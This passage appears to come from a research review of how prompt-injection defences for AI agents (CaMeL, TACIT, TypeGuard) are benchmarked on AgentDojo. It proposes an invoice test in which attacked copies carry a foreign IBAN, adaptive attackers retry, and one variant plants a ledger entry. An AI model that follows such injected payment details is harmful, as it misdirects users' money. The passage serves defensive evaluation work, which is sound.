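A system's score depends heavily on how it is tested. The TACIT paper cites completion rates of 48.6% and 68.6% for CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* measured between 19% and 29% for CaMeL on the same tasks, with newer models and strict policy checks. A smaller gap between two systems tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

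The number of attacks and how the agents work also differ. TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks across four suites, but its researchers ran each pair only once per model. Garby and colleagues ran each pair three times on one suite. They add that TACIT and TypeGuard let an agent write new code after it has seen untrusted data, so almost every pair tests enforcement in those systems. The 97 pairs that a fixed plan can stop are harder for such agents.

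AgentDojo doesn't provide labels, so researchers also have to supply their own. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but someone labeling a real mailbox doesn't know which fields attackers will choose.

Attack scores must be corrected by hand because AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden tool call, even if the policy blocks the call. In the runs with replaced prompts, the scoring code also counted visits to a fixed web address as attacks in 29 of 2,940 cases. The researchers considered none of these a security violation.

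### A test of the endorser alone

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out another fault in AgentDojo's bill task. The planted text overwrites the details of the real bill, so no agent can pay it. Even the best endorser can only refuse, so the task can't distinguish it from one that refuses everything.

A better test would include both genuine and false values, and make sure that each one reaches the endorser. For invoices, it could work like this:

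1. The researchers prepare 400 genuine invoices, 80 of them from suppliers not yet in the ledger. They record the correct account for each in an answer key that the agent cannot read.
2. They make an attacked copy of each invoice, with a well-formed IBAN that belongs to someone else.
3. Attackers who have read the validator's code may rewrite anything in the attacked copies and try again after a refusal, up to a fixed limit. They cannot change the ledger.
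4. A fixed program extracts the account number from each invoice and passes it to the endorser, along with the user's request and any text the endorser normally reads.
5. The researchers compare the account in each resulting payment order with the answer key.

They should report wrong endorsements, wrong refusals and requests to the user separately, as Santos-Grueiro does with unauthorised actions and false refusals. A single score could hide the fact that an endorser is safe only because it refuses nearly everything. The expected results for some simple endorsers show the difference:

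| Endorser | Wrong endorsements, of 400 | Wrong refusals, of 400 | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Requires a match with the named supplier's ledger entry | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Requires a match, but asks the user if there is none | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | 480 |

A planner that decides from the user's request alone must make the same decision about a genuine invoice and its attacked copy, because the request is the same. If it always endorses the account number, it gets the results in the top row. A model that reads the invoice might do better, and this test would measure how much better.

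The number of invoices matters because a perfect score on a small test leaves considerable doubt. If an endorser rejects the false value in all n independent cases, the lower end of the 95% interval that Garby and colleagues use is

n / (n + 3.84)

For the 47 pairs tested, the lower bound of the interval is 92.4%. Reaching 99% takes 381 independent cases, and rerunning the same case doesn't count as another. The interval applies only to attacks like those tested, so the test should include attackers with different strategies.

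A separate version should let the attacker add one entry to the ledger before the invoices arrive. The attacker's account number would then match the ledger and pass that check, and the researchers could see whether another check, such as a required phone call, stops the payment.
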